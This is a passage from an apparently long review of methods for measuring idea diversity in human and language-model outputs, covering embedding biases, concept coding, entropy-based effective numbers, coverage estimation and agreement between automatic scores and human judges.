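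The effect of length was large enough to produce a false finding. An earlier analysis by Liu concluded that conservative users' comments became more alike after late 2022 relative to their previous trend, while liberal users' comments changed far less. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a randomly chosen one of similar length, from any group and any month. This placebo removed the original topics, dates and authors but still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. The conservative users' comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped, and the score mostly reflected that change.

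Varied content, rather than length itself, may be the underlying cause. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) describes an experiment that built longer texts by repeating one sentence, joining consecutive sentences, or joining random ones. The embeddings crowded together much more when the added sentences brought in new content, especially random content. This fits how pooling works, because averaging over many different sentences loses what is specific to each and leaves long, varied texts near a common centre. A longer product description may therefore look more typical because it mentions more things.

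A common correction for high baseline similarity is *centring*, which subtracts the average embedding from every embedding and rescales the results to length 1. Liu and Shu found that after centring, the DeBERTa-v3 similarity of the shortened comments varied with length, from 0.337 at ten words to 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150. They also found that centring with rescaling could reverse a real effect in data from Doshi and Hauser's story experiment. They instead recommend comparing texts within bands of similar length and averaging the results. The placebo is also a useful check for a study of ideas because it needs no new embeddings.

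### Choosing a threshold

The share of unique ideas also depends on the similarity threshold the researcher sets. Meincke and colleagues treated ideas scoring above 0.8 as identical, a value they chose by testing. They warn that changing the encoder "could yield dramatically different results". In the Reddit data, for instance, the average pair of random comments would count as identical at a threshold of 0.8 under DeBERTa-v3 but would fall far below that threshold under mpnet.

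Pool size also affects the share of ideas counted as unique, because a larger pool gives each idea more chances to match another. Deng and colleagues applied the 0.8 threshold to ideas from GPT-4o without special prompting. In pools of 100 ideas, 86.4% were unique on average, but in the full pool of 990 only 47.8% were. For human ideas, the share hardly changed, at 99.3% and 98.8%. With the same ideators, encoder and threshold, the gap between people and the model was 13 percentage points in the small pools and 51 in the large one.

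### Rewriting every idea in the same style

If style inflates the gap between people and models, the gap should shrink when every idea is written in the same style. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this on their 400 student products. GPT-4 had written half of its ideas without examples and half after seeing six successful ideas. The students used first-person anecdotes, rhetorical questions and exclamations, while GPT-4 wrote in even, third-person prose.

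The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite all 400 descriptions, including GPT-4's own, as if GPT-4 had written them. They gave the model two real GPT-4 descriptions to imitate and told it to keep all the original content, invent no features and stay within five words of the original length. If a rewrite missed the length limit, they tried up to two more times. They then computed the average pairwise similarity within each group before and after the rewriting.

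| Gap in average similarity | Before | After | After, adjusted for word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without examples minus students | 0.193 | 0.154 | 0.149 |
| GPT-4 with examples minus students | 0.207 | 0.186 | 0.177 |

After rewriting, 80% of the gap remained for the ideas without examples and 90% for those with examples. Terwiesch and colleagues suggest that the students' varied style accounted for the 10–20% that disappeared, and conclude that the rest reflects real differences in topic.

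Removing anecdotes, questions and exclamations did not close most of the gap, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the style explanation, that these features created most of it. Differences in average length cannot explain much of the gap either, since adjusting for word count changed the results only slightly.

The conclusion about topics is less secure because the rewriting deliberately preserved every feature in the original. If a model had put an app and a sensor into both a kettlebell and a jump rope, the new descriptions would still contain them. The remaining gap could include repeated accessories as well as repeated concepts. Similarly, if one person's fruit idea listed apples and cherries and another's mentioned vegetables, a change of tone would not make them match. The control removes much of the variation in how people and models phrase their ideas, but not in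 which details they include.

It also depends on how faithfully Claude followed the prompt. To check whether the rewriting preserved each idea's meaning, Terwiesch and colleagues computed the similarity between each original and its rewritten version. This check uses the same encoder whose sensitivity to style is in question, so a low similarity could mean that either the style or the meaning had changed. People comparing the two versions could have distinguished a change in style from a change in meaning. The 80% and 90% figures come from one encoder, one product category and a GPT-4 version from March 2023, so they are not a general estimate of how much style contributes.

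### How much larger does the gap look?

Deng and colleagues scored the same pools of ideas with both embeddings and their content labels. They drew 100 random groups of ten people and 100 groups of ten GPT-4o sessions, with ten ideas from each person or session. For each score, they divided the difference between the human and model averages by how much that score typically varied between draws. The result, a *standardized gap*, puts scores with different units on a common scale.

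| Score | People | GPT-4o | Standardized gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 26.34 | 18.76 | 6.82 |
| Number of category combinations | 59.22 | 39.54 | 5.03 |
| Mean pairwise category distance | 2.403 | 2.050 | 6.62 |
| Share of unique ideas, threshold 0.8 | 99.3% | 86.4% | 4.59 |
| Distance to the mean of the others, times 100 | 11.53 | 7.01 | 16.40 |

The distance to the mean gives a standardized gap 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as those from the three content-based scores, but the share of unique ideas gives a smaller gap than all three. Deng and colleagues write in their appendix that the comparison does not establish "a single true gap or an inflation factor". They are less careful in the main text, where they state that embedding-based measures tend to exaggerate the gap, although this is true of only one of the two they tested.

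Part of the difference comes from standardizing the gap. A standardized gap can be large because the averages are far apart or because the score varies little between draws. The distance to the mean averages over all 100 ideas in a pool, and for GPT-4o its standard deviation across draws was only 0.12. The scores are closer together when compared as ratios. People's pools score 64% higher than GPT-4o's on distance to the mean, 15% higher on the share of unique ideas, and between 17% and 50% higher on the content-based scores. The human pools were also close to the 100% maximum for the share of unique ideas, so that score could hardly have shown a larger advantage for people at this pool size.

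The two embedding scores also used different encoders, so differences between their results could come from the formula, the encoder or both. Deng and colleagues measured distance to the mean with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which has a high baseline similarity. Even the 990 human ideas had an average similarity of 0.88 to the mean of the others.

GPT-4o without special prompting is less diverse than people on both embedding scores, but which prompt increases diversity most depends on the score. Giving each session a different ordinary persona raised the share of unique ideas to 97.9%, while asking the model to draft short titles and revise them to be more distinct raised it to 78.0%. The revised ideas scored higher on distance to the mean, at 9.3 compared with 8.5 for the persona ideas. One possible reason is that personas remove near-duplicates, which the threshold detects, without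 moving the whole pool as far from its centre.

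## How can ideas be counted by concept?

Concept coding gives each idea one or more labels for its content and measures diversity using the labels instead of the text. Ideas A and B in the traffic pool would both get the label "congestion charge", although they share no words. Coding takes more judgment than computing embeddings, because someone has to decide what the labels are. But anyone who doubts a result can read the ideas under a label and see whether they belong together.

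### Building the categories

A coder first decides which differences matter, then drafts labels from a sample of the ideas. The coder merges labels that overlap and splits labels that cover two distinct things until most ideas clearly fit one label. The coder then labels every idea using the final list, and a second coder independently labels the same ideas to show how much the result depends on the coder.

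Deng and colleagues followed roughly these steps for their fitness products, using language models to label the ideas on three dimensions: fitness goal, psychological need and product form. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled every idea without a fixed list, which produced 49 goals, 106 needs and 37 forms. It then grouped these into seven themes per dimension. The researchers revised the 21 themes into 28 categories: 9 goals, 9 needs and 10 forms.

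| Change | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Split | "Flexibility & Mobility" became separate categories for range of motion and for balance | Stretching aids and balance boards serve different goals |
| Merge | "Guidance & Instruction" joined "Progress Tracking & Feedback" | A product that corrects the user's form fitted both |
| Move | "Nutrition & Hydration" left the goals, and "Consumables" joined the forms | A supplement is a kind of product, not a goal |
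| Add | "Fun & Engagement" joined the needs | Games were common but had no theme |

They also dropped a fourth dimension, core function, because it duplicated the psychological need dimension. GPT-4o then assigned each idea exactly one category on each dimension. For example, a portable dumbbell set for travellers falls under "Strength & Muscle", "Convenience & Access" and "Traditional Equipment".

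### Three scores from one set of labels

Deng and colleagues compute three scores from these labels and illustrate the scores with two ideas. The first idea has the labels "Cardio & Endurance", "Progress & Mastery" and "Subscription / Coaching". The second has "Strength & Muscle", "Progress & Mastery" and "Smart Equipment".

- The ideas cover 5 of the 28 categories, because they share one label.
- They cover 2 of the 810 possible combinations of a goal, a need and a form (9 × 9 × 10).
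- They differ on 2 of the 3 dimensions. For a larger pool, the score is the average over all pairs.

The first two scores treat a category or combination as covered whether it contains one idea or five hundred. The pairwise score also reflects how common each category is. If $p_{jk}$ is the share of ideas in category $k$ of dimension $j$, then for a large pool

$$d\approx\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(1-\sum_k p_{jk}^2\right)$$

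Each term in the outer sum is the chance that two randomly chosen ideas differ on that dimension. A single pair can reach the maximum of 3, but some ideas in a large pool must share categories, which lowers its score. A perfectly even spread over 9, 9 and 10 categories gives about 2.68. The human average of 2.40 in pools of 100 ideas is therefore closer to the practical limit than a comparison with 3 suggests.

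These categories would probably correct the embedding errors described earlier. The smart kettlebell and the smart jump rope would differ in fitness goal but share the other two labels, so their distance would be 1. The two suggestions to eat fruit would most likely share all three labels, giving a distance of 0. But the categories are too broad to separate every mechanism. A dumbbell that counts repetitions and one that vibrates when the user's form slips could easily get the same three labels.

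### Entropy and the effective number

Suppose that 98 of 100 traffic ideas propose a fee, one proposes a bonus and one proposes staggered hours. The pool covers three approaches, as many as a pool split evenly among them. *Shannon entropy* separates the two cases. If $p_i$ is the share of ideas in category $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when every idea falls in the same category and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$, when all $K$ categories are equally common. *Evenness* is the entropy divided by this maximum. The *effective number*, $2^H$, is the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy. It is 3 for the even pool and 1.12 for the pool dominated by fees.

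In the original traffic pool, half the ideas propose a fee, a quarter a bonus and a quarter a change of schedule. The entropy is

$$H=\tfrac12\log_2 2+\tfrac14\log_2 4+\tfrac14\log_2 4=1.5\text{ bits}$$

and the effective number is $2^{1.5}$, or 2.83. Repeating the calculation at each level gives a different answer for the same four ideas:

| Level | Labels for A, B, C, D | Entropy (bits) | Ceiling (bits) | Evenness | Effective number |
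|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Four distinct texts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Approach | Fee, fee, bonus, schedule | 1.5 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 2.83 |
| Family of approaches | Price, price, price, schedule | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| Framing | Peak demand for all four | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 1 |

Reporting diversity at several levels helps show where ideas repeat. Here the wording is fully varied and the approaches are nearly as varied, but all the ideas share the same framing.

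Evenness depends on which categories $K$ counts. If a pool is split equally between fees and bonuses, its evenness is 1 when $K$ counts only the approaches that occur, but one-third when $K$ counts all eight approaches on a coder's list. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the concepts in models' outputs, uses a list fixed in advance, with an extra category for anything that doesn't fit the others.

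Effective numbers are easier to compare than entropies. Going from 8 equally common approaches to 16 raises the entropy by a third, from 3 bits to 4, but doubles the effective number. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) credits this argument to the ecologist Lou Jost, who pointed out that a community of $N$ equally common species should have a diversity of $N$, not $\log N$.

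Ecologists use a whole family of effective numbers, the *Hill numbers*:

$${}^{q}D=\left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

A higher $q$ gives more weight to common categories. For the four traffic ideas, $q=0$ counts the approaches and gives 3. The result approaches the entropy-based value of 2.83 as $q$ approaches 1, and $q=2$ gives 2.67. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) describes a growing consensus around effective numbers in ecology, after so many competing measures had appeared that one critic called species diversity a "nonconcept". If ideas in the same category have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have 0, the Vendi score equals the entropy-based effective number.

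### Buckets, synopses and key points

Fixed categories don't suit every task. In the alternative uses task, a common creativity test, people list unusual uses for an everyday object. Nobody can list all the possible uses beforehand, so researchers sort the answers into *buckets*, one for each use. For a brick, "hold papers down" and "use as a paperweight" go in the same bucket.

Bangash, Veera and colleagues (2025) automated this sorting in *MUSERAG*. For each new idea, their program uses embeddings to find the ten most similar existing buckets, and a language model decides whether the idea rephrases one of them. If it doesn't, the idea starts a new bucket. The embeddings only narrow the search, so two ideas with similar embeddings can still go into different buckets. But if the right bucket is not among the ten, the program may create a duplicate.

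Stories need a different treatment because two stories rarely match as a whole. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) had GPT-5.4 reduce each story to a one-sentence synopsis of the main character, situation, conflict and outcome, and then compared embeddings of the synopses. They read a random tenth of the synopses and found them all appropriate. This suggests the synopses were accurate, but an accurate synopsis can still omit the detail that sets a story apart.

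The choice of representation changed the size of the gap between people and models. Azad and Baten measure diversity as 1 minus the average similarity of pairs, then divide the model's score by the human score, so a ratio of 1 means equal diversity. GPT-5.4's stories scored 0.37 on full text and 0.51 on synopses, so some of the sameness was in the prose and not in the plot. For object uses, its ratio was 0.53 with embeddings and 0.87 with buckets, but these two ratios are on different scales. With buckets, similarity is the chance that two ideas propose the same use, so even a ratio of 0.87 implies that at least 13% of GPT-5.4's pairs did so on average.

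An essay usually makes several points, so a single label would leave out most of its content. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had a model extract three to five key points from each essay, taking distinct claims from arguments and themes or plot elements from creative pieces. They then compared the embeddings of these points across writers. Like synopses, key points remove much of the style, but researchers must still decide how similar two points must be to count as the same idea.

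In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) split models' answers into individual claims. Rather than relying on similarity alone, they group two claims only if a model trained to judge implication finds that each implies the other. "Congestion charges cut traffic in London and Stockholm" implies "Congestion charges cut traffic in London", but not the reverse, so the two would not be grouped. Researchers can also label the approach of a mathematical proof or the type of method used in a safety experiment, or represent an idea as a graph of connected parts.

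### Pool size and unseen concepts

A larger pool of ideas usually contains more categories, even if its source is no more diverse. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* reports that the number of species in a sample depends heavily on sample size, while entropy-based diversity depends on it moderately and the $q=2$ Hill number only weakly.

Pool size can also change a comparison between two sources. In Deng and colleagues' study, the human advantage over GPT-4o shrank on one score and grew on another as the pools got larger:

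| Score | Ideas per pool | People | GPT-4o | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 100 | 26.3 | 18.8 | 40% |
| Categories | 990 | 28 | 23 | 22% |
| Combinations | 100 | 59.2 | 39.5 | 50% |
| Combinations | 990 | 208 | 89 | 134% |

In the large pool, people's ideas already covered all 28 categories, so their count could not rise further, while GPT-4o's was still rising. With 810 possible combinations, people could keep adding new ones, while GPT-4o repeated combinations more often.

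*Rarefaction* puts pools of different sizes on an equal footing. The analyst draws many random samples from the larger pool, each the size of the smaller one, and averages their category counts. There is also an exact formula. If category $i$ contains $N_i$ of the pool's $N$ ideas, the expected number of categories in a sample of $n$ is

$$E[S_n]=\sum_i\left[1-\binom{N-N_i}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}\right]$$

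For two ideas drawn from the traffic pool, this gives an average of 1.83 approaches, because five of the six possible pairs contain two approaches and the pair A and B contains one. One person's ideas tend to resemble each other, so when each person contributes several, the analyst should draw people instead of single ideas.

Samples of equal size can still mislead, as Wright and colleagues explain. A hundred ideas may exhaust a repetitive source but miss much of a varied one, so the comparison understates the difference. They therefore match samples by *coverage*, the share of a source's output that belongs to categories already seen. If $f_1$ categories occur once and $f_2$ occur twice among $n$ items, the estimated coverage is

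$$C=1-\frac{f_1/n}{1+\dfrac{2f_2}{(n-1)\,f_1}}$$

Suppose that 100 traffic ideas contain 30 approaches, of which 12 occur once and 6 occur twice. The coverage is about 88%, so roughly one in eight new ideas should use an approach not yet in the sample. If another source has a coverage of 95%, the analyst reduces that source's sample until its coverage is also 88%, then compares the two sources' effective numbers of approaches.

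With this method, Wright and colleagues found that the effective number of claims per topic averaged 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model they tested, and 3,110 for the top Google results. They had too few search results to match the coverage fully, so the true gap is probably larger.

Other estimators predict how many categories a sample has missed. The best known, *Chao1*, adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the observed count. In the example, it adds 12 unseen approaches to the 30 observed, for a total of 42. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to music, stresses that the result is a lower bound. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related method to predict how many new items, such as theorems, a model would produce if researchers kept querying it. This could help a team decide whether to generate more ideas.

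Very small samples are a problem for all these methods. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) considers a source whose second category is half as common as its first, its third a third as common, and so on. If the source has more than four categories, ten outputs should miss at least one. The simplest correction divides the observed count by $1-f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of categories seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of outputs. It fails when every output falls in its own category, because the divisor is then zero.

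Coding errors also strongly affect estimates of unseen categories. Suppose that 3 of the 12 approaches seen once are paraphrases of common ones that the coder failed to recognize. Correcting them lowers the observed count from 30 to 27 and the Chao1 total from 42 to about 34.

How finely the items are grouped matters even more. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped the same items by word overlap at two settings. With fine groups, nearly every additional item counted as new, so the supply looked endless. Coarse groups gave finite estimated totals, from about 191 for one task to about 550 for another.

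Estimating average pairwise similarity takes far fewer ideas than counting concepts. In Azad and Baten's study, average similarity changed by about 0.1% at most as samples grew from 40 to 50 model outputs. But 50 outputs may not be enough to list a model's concepts, because the number of concepts found can keep rising with sample size, while the expected similarity of a random pair stays the same.

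### Granularity and catch-all categories

Careful coders can count very different numbers of concepts in the same set of ideas. In the data that Bangash and colleagues used, two trained research assistants followed the same published rules to sort about 1,140 uses for each of five objects. One made about 400 buckets per object and the other about 231. Their agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping. The first coder's buckets mostly fitted inside the second's, so they disagreed more about how finely to split the ideas than about which ideas were related.

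If one coder had labeled the human ideas and another the model's, a difference between the coders could have looked like a difference in diversity. The same coder should therefore label every pool in a comparison, preferably without knowing where each idea came from. The best version of the automated program had an agreement of 0.59 with the first coder. Standard clustering of embeddings reached at most 0.39 and made between 588 and 838 buckets per object, which suggests it often counted a rephrasing as a new use.

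Catch-all categories cause the opposite error by grouping ideas that have little in common. Deng and colleagues decided against an "Other" category, but their "General Wellness" category covers ideas with no dominant fitness goal, and "None/Functional Only" covers products that meet no psychological need. Two unrelated products in the same one of these categories count as alike on that dimension. This could hide diversity in whichever pool has more unusual ideas. Reporting the share of each pool in these categories would show how serious the problem is.

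### Models that code other models' ideas

GPT-4o both generated ideas and labelled them in Deng and colleagues' main analysis. A model that tends to overlook a distinction when proposing products might also overlook it when sorting them. To check this, the researchers used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to label ideas from GPT-4o, gpt-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, covering five of the six possible pairings of generator and labeller.

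The two coders chose the same label 76.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.70, and it was lowest for psychological need, at 0.64. Agreement on full combinations must be lower, since all three labels have to match. If disagreements on the three dimensions were independent, the coders would agree on the full combination for about 45% of ideas.

The prompting methods nevertheless ranked almost the same by combinations covered in every pairing, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Ideas generated without special prompting always came last. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than any single label or count.

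| Source of 990 ideas | Combinations, GPT-4o coding | Combinations, Gemini coding |
|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 224 |
| GPT-4o, no special prompt | 89 | 90 |
| GPT-4o, drafting and revising titles | 162 | 167 |
| Gemini, no special prompt | 63 | 58 |
| Gemini, drafting and revising titles | 135 | 109 |

These counts weakly suggest that the Gemini coder misses some combinations in ideas from its own model family. It found slightly more combinations than the GPT-4o coder in the ideas of people and GPT-4o, but fewer in these two sets from its own family. This may be noise, because the Gemini coder also found slightly more combinations than the GPT-4o coder when Gemini wrote as different personas.

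Using both models as coders also can't reveal a distinction that the 28 categories lack, because both models used the same list. People could test for such gaps by sorting a sample of the ideas into their own categories without seeing the list.

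## Do automatic scores agree with human judges?

Researchers usually test an automatic diversity score by comparing it with people's judgments, because there is no known correct score for a pool of ideas. The result depends on how the researchers ask the question, how well the judges agree with one another and how difficult the examples are.

### Ways of asking people

The most direct method is to show someone two ideas and ask how similar they are, or whether one duplicates the other. Averaging the answers over all pairs gives a score for the pool. But at 30 seconds per pair, one judge would need about 41 hours to rate all 4,950 pairs in a pool of 100 ideas. Meincke and colleagues cited this problem of scale as one reason they used cosine similarity instead.

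Rating a whole set at once takes far less work than rating its responses in pairs. Tevet and Berant tried both methods on model-written replies to online comments, generated at different temperatures. Whole-set ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with temperature, compared with 0.74 for averaged pair ratings, which cost about three times as much. In pilot tests, though, people struggled to rate sets of more than ten responses.

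For larger pools, judges can sort the ideas into groups. They can also compare each new idea with an existing set, rate how much it adds and name any idea it duplicates. In a third method, judges see a source idea and two others and pick the one closer to the source, so they don't have to decide what "somewhat similar" means.

A program can also shortlist the pairs worth judging. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared each research proposal with only the five nearest documents in a pool. For 100 ideas, that would mean at most 500 comparisons. The search ranked documents by shared words and by embeddings, so the judge may never see a repeated idea in unfamiliar wording.

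### How well do people agree?

Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two judges who each call a random 90% of pairs "different" will agree on 82% of pairs by luck. Kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If the two judges actually agree on 91% of pairs, kappa is only 0.5.

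Agreement among human judges varies widely with the task. In *Re-Search* (2026), people chose which idea in each of 498 pairs was closer to a given solution, with a kappa of 0.83. Zhang and colleagues asked five linguistically trained annotators which of two sets of sentences was more diverse, and kappa was 0.45. When Jain and colleagues asked people whether two responses were meaningfully different, the annotators agreed 99% of the time on questions with one correct answer but 74% of the time on creative writing.

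Low agreement between judges limits how closely any automatic score can match their ratings. Suppose two judges' ratings have a correlation of $r$, and their errors are independent. A score that perfectly captured what the judges have in common would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{r}$ with either of them, because it could not predict their individual errors. For example, in *InsightPro* (2026), three experts rated research ideas on qualities such as novelty and soundness. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.57, so the ceiling against one expert is about 0.75. A language model's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts', which is close to the experts' agreement with one another but leaves room for improvement.

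Averaging the ratings of several judges cancels some of their errors and raises the highest correlation an automatic score can reach. With three such experts, that maximum would be about 0.89. A correlation of 0.6 can therefore be close to the maximum or well below it, depending on the judges.

### Separating form from content

Tevet and Berant also used their varied and rephrased sets of responses to measure how well people detect the difference. Crowdworkers who had not written the sets rated the diversity of each one without knowing which kind it was, and the researchers averaged ten ratings per set. The table shows each score's rank correlation with whether a set was varied or rephrased.

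| Score | Story endings | Replies to comments | Sentence completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The highest possible value is about 0.87, because the two kinds of set were equally common and a yes-or-no label produces many ties. People were therefore almost perfect on story endings, where a single cutoff on their average rating classified 95% of the sets correctly. Replies were harder for everyone. When the sets differed in temperature instead, the order reversed, and people scored below distinct-n on all three tasks, with values of 0.69 to 0.81.

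In 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran a larger follow-up to this test, using GPT-4o's ratings instead of people's. Embedding scores matched GPT-4o's judgment of which of two sets was more diverse in 72% to 81% of cases. Self-BLEU matched it in 48% to 53% of cases, which is about chance, and in only 28% to 43% for sets of nonsensical or scrambled sentences.

These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, so they are only indirect evidence of agreement with people. In a check on 70 pairs of sets, GPT-4o matched the human annotators 80.6% of the time on average. If that rate held throughout, a score that agreed with GPT-4o in 81% of cases could agree with a person in as few as 62%.

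### Designers and embedding clusters

In an earlier study, embeddings matched expert opinion well. Sankar and Sen (2024), in *A Novel Mathematical Framework for Objective Characterization of Ideas*, had a language model generate 100 ideas for each of six design problems, such as drying umbrellas or disinfecting shoes. They embedded the ideas, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and used an algorithm to find clusters of nearby points.

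They drew two reference ideas at random from each set and paired each one with an idea from its own cluster, one from a neighbouring cluster and one from a distant cluster. Thirty designers, each with more than five years' experience, labelled every pairing "very similar", "somewhat similar" or "very different" without knowing which clusters the ideas came from.

The designers' most common label matched the clusters in 32 of the 36 pairings, and it was always "very different" for the distant idea. The four exceptions came from two reference ideas for which the designers swapped the labels of the two nearer ideas. One of these reference ideas was an ultrasonic cleaner that shakes food off dishes. The designers found it more similar to a sink attachment that sprays food off than to a device that sterilizes clean dishes with ultraviolet light. The embeddings had put the cleaner in the same cluster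 as the sterilizer and the sink attachment in the neighbouring cluster, even though the cleaner and the attachment do the same job.

### Comparing ideas part by part

*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score meant to avoid this kind of error. A language model first splits each idea into three layers: *purposes* (the goals it serves), *mechanisms* (the effects that achieve them) and *implementations* (the specific devices, materials or procedures). It also marks one purpose and one mechanism as the core of the idea. For a machine that shakes dirt off clothes with ultrasound and then blows them dry, the core mechanism is the vibration, and the drying is a supporting feature.

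The method then builds one graph for the whole pool:

1. It computes an embedding for each short item, such as "dislodge dirt by vibration", and clusters similar items within each layer. Each cluster becomes a concept.
2. It ties each item to its three nearest concepts, with the most weight on the closest, so that an item near a boundary does not have to fall on one side.
3. It links concepts in different layers when an idea connects them, for example when a mechanism serves a purpose.

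To compare two ideas, the program finds the best match for each item in the other idea and averages these matches within each layer, giving core items slightly more weight. The final similarity is

$$S=0.2\,S_{\text{purpose}}+0.4\,S_{\text{mechanism}}+0.3\,S_{\text{implementation}}+0.1\,S_{\text{links}}$$

The diversity of a set is the amount of the graph it covers. Each concept adds only its highest coverage by any single idea. If three ideas cover a concept with strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, it adds 0.8 to the score, so another idea of the same kind adds almost nothing. The language model reads each idea once, so 100 ideas take 100 calls, while comparing every pair would take 4,950.

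### Choosing ideas to add to a set

Yang and colleagues tested this diversity score on four design problems, including a travel exercise device and a measuring cup for blind people. GPT-5.2 wrote 100 ideas for each problem. The researchers treated 40 of them as an existing set and used two methods to choose ten additions each from the remaining 60. StructSim added ideas one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increased its coverage. The embedding baseline repeatedly chose the idea furthest from its nearest neighbour in the set so far.

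Twelve engineers took part, three for each problem. They first sorted the 40 existing ideas into groups on a digital canvas to get familiar with them. They then rated from 1 to 5 how novel each added idea was compared with those 40. If they thought an added idea was redundant, they named the existing idea it repeated.

Excluding ideas that both methods chose, the engineers gave StructSim's choices an average rating of 3.37 and the embedding baseline's 2.12. Their ratings were consistent. The reliability of the averaged ratings was 0.88 out of 1, which implies about 0.70 for a single engineer.

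This is strong evidence that StructSim chose better additions than this baseline, but the graph may not be the only reason. StructSim also selected ideas that covered many new concepts, which may favour proposals with more parts, while the baseline selected isolated ideas. A version of the baseline with a coverage rule would have separated the effect of the graph from that of the selection rule. The engineers rated only ideas that one of the methods had chosen, so the study does not show how ten random additions would have scored.

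### When wording points to the wrong idea

In the second experiment, the engineers saw triples, each with a source idea and two variants, and chose the variant more similar to the source, or neither. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the variants from 60 source ideas per problem, keeping or changing the core mechanism, the implementation or the supporting features. A majority chose one of the variants in 233 of the 240 triples. StructSim matched the majority choice in 87.1% of these, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The plain embedding baseline matched it in 52.4%, and a stronger version matched it in 56.2% by adding an embedding of a short description of how the idea works.

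The instructions for writing the variants explain much of this gap. A variant that kept the source's implementation or supporting features had to use very different words, while a variant that changed them had to reuse the source's wording. The right answer, the wrong answer or both could therefore share the source's wording, depending on how the researchers combined the variants. The table covers the 212 triples in which most of the engineers chose the variant that the researchers had designed to be closer to the source.

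| Closer variant | Other variant | Variant that echoes the source | StructSim | Plain embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism, different support | Different mechanism, same support | Closer | 97% | 79% |
| Same mechanism, different implementation | Different mechanism, same implementation | Closer | 94% | 81% |
| Same mechanism, different implementation | Both different | Both | 92% | 94% |
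| Same mechanism and implementation | Both different | Other | 85% | 60% |
| Same mechanism and support | Same mechanism, different support | Other | 81% | 5% |
| Same mechanism and implementation | Same mechanism, different implementation | Other | 69% | 3% |

In the first three rows, where the wording did not favour the wrong answer, embeddings were right in 85 of 100 triples and StructSim in 94. In the last three, embeddings were right in 27 of 112 and StructSim in 88. Yang and colleagues did not expect the 60% result, because a variant that matches the source in both respects should be easy to recognize. But that variant used unfamiliar words, and its competitor reused words from the source.

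Misleading wording was common in this test, so the overall figure of 52.4% does not measure how accurate embeddings are on ordinary ideas. The test also suits StructSim, because the researchers varied the same parts that the method separates. StructSim's weakest result, 69%, came mostly from triples in which all three implementations were in the same cluster.

This also explains why embeddings did so well with the 30 designers. Sankar and Sen compared ideas from near and distant clusters, where the differences were large, and nobody had reworded the ideas to mislead the encoder. Many of the triples required a finer distinction between two variants that shared a mechanism. Embeddings can reliably tell a shoe spray from a shoe-polishing robot and still fail to recognize a paraphrase. A diversity score needs to separate unrelated ideas and also find repeated ones.

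### Language models as judges

A language model can also compare ideas directly, but its answers depend on the format of the question. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second set 87% of the time, even though they had shuffled the order. To avoid this, they had it rate each set separately five times and averaged the ratings.

Models agree well with human judges when the question is specific. In *Re-Search*, a panel of three models judged which of two ideas was closer to the given solution, or whether they were tied, and matched the human majority in 91.2% of pairs. Jain and colleagues told three models which kind of difference mattered for each task. Across 105 pairs of responses, the models' verdicts correlated with the human majority's at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embeddings and 0.63 for vocabulary. On design problems, the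 category closest to the ideas discussed here, the models scored 0.83 to 1.00 and embeddings 0.66. On creative writing, embeddings scored 0.79 and beat two of the three models. Each category had only 15 pairs, so these category results are rough.

Automatic scores and human judges can agree on which method is more diverse overall but disagree on individual cases. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compares a new training method with a baseline on 18 prompts. People favoured the new method on 17 prompts, and a model judge favoured it on 16. The paper calls the two sets of scores highly correlated, but the correlation between its published scores for the 18 prompts is only about 0.41.

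Poor writing can also affect the comparison. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tests several ways to get varied creative text from small models. With one model and dataset, verbalized sampling had higher embedding diversity than the paper's own method, but a Gemini judge rated its diversity at 1.5, compared with 3.9 for the paper's method. The judge also rated the quality of the verbalized sampling outputs at 1.1, on a scale that starts at 1. Either incoherent text raised the embedding score, or the bad writing lowered the judge's diversity rating.

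StructSim's advantage over a model judge is less certain than its advantage over embeddings. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate the additions that the two methods had chosen, and selected the ten it rated highest for each problem. The engineers gave these an average rating of 2.86, or 2.94 when GPT-5.5's prompt explained how to compare purposes, mechanisms and implementations. StructSim's choices averaged 3.21 on the same basis, but neither difference was statistically significant. The triples experiment did not include a model judge.

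### Are human judges swayed by wording too?

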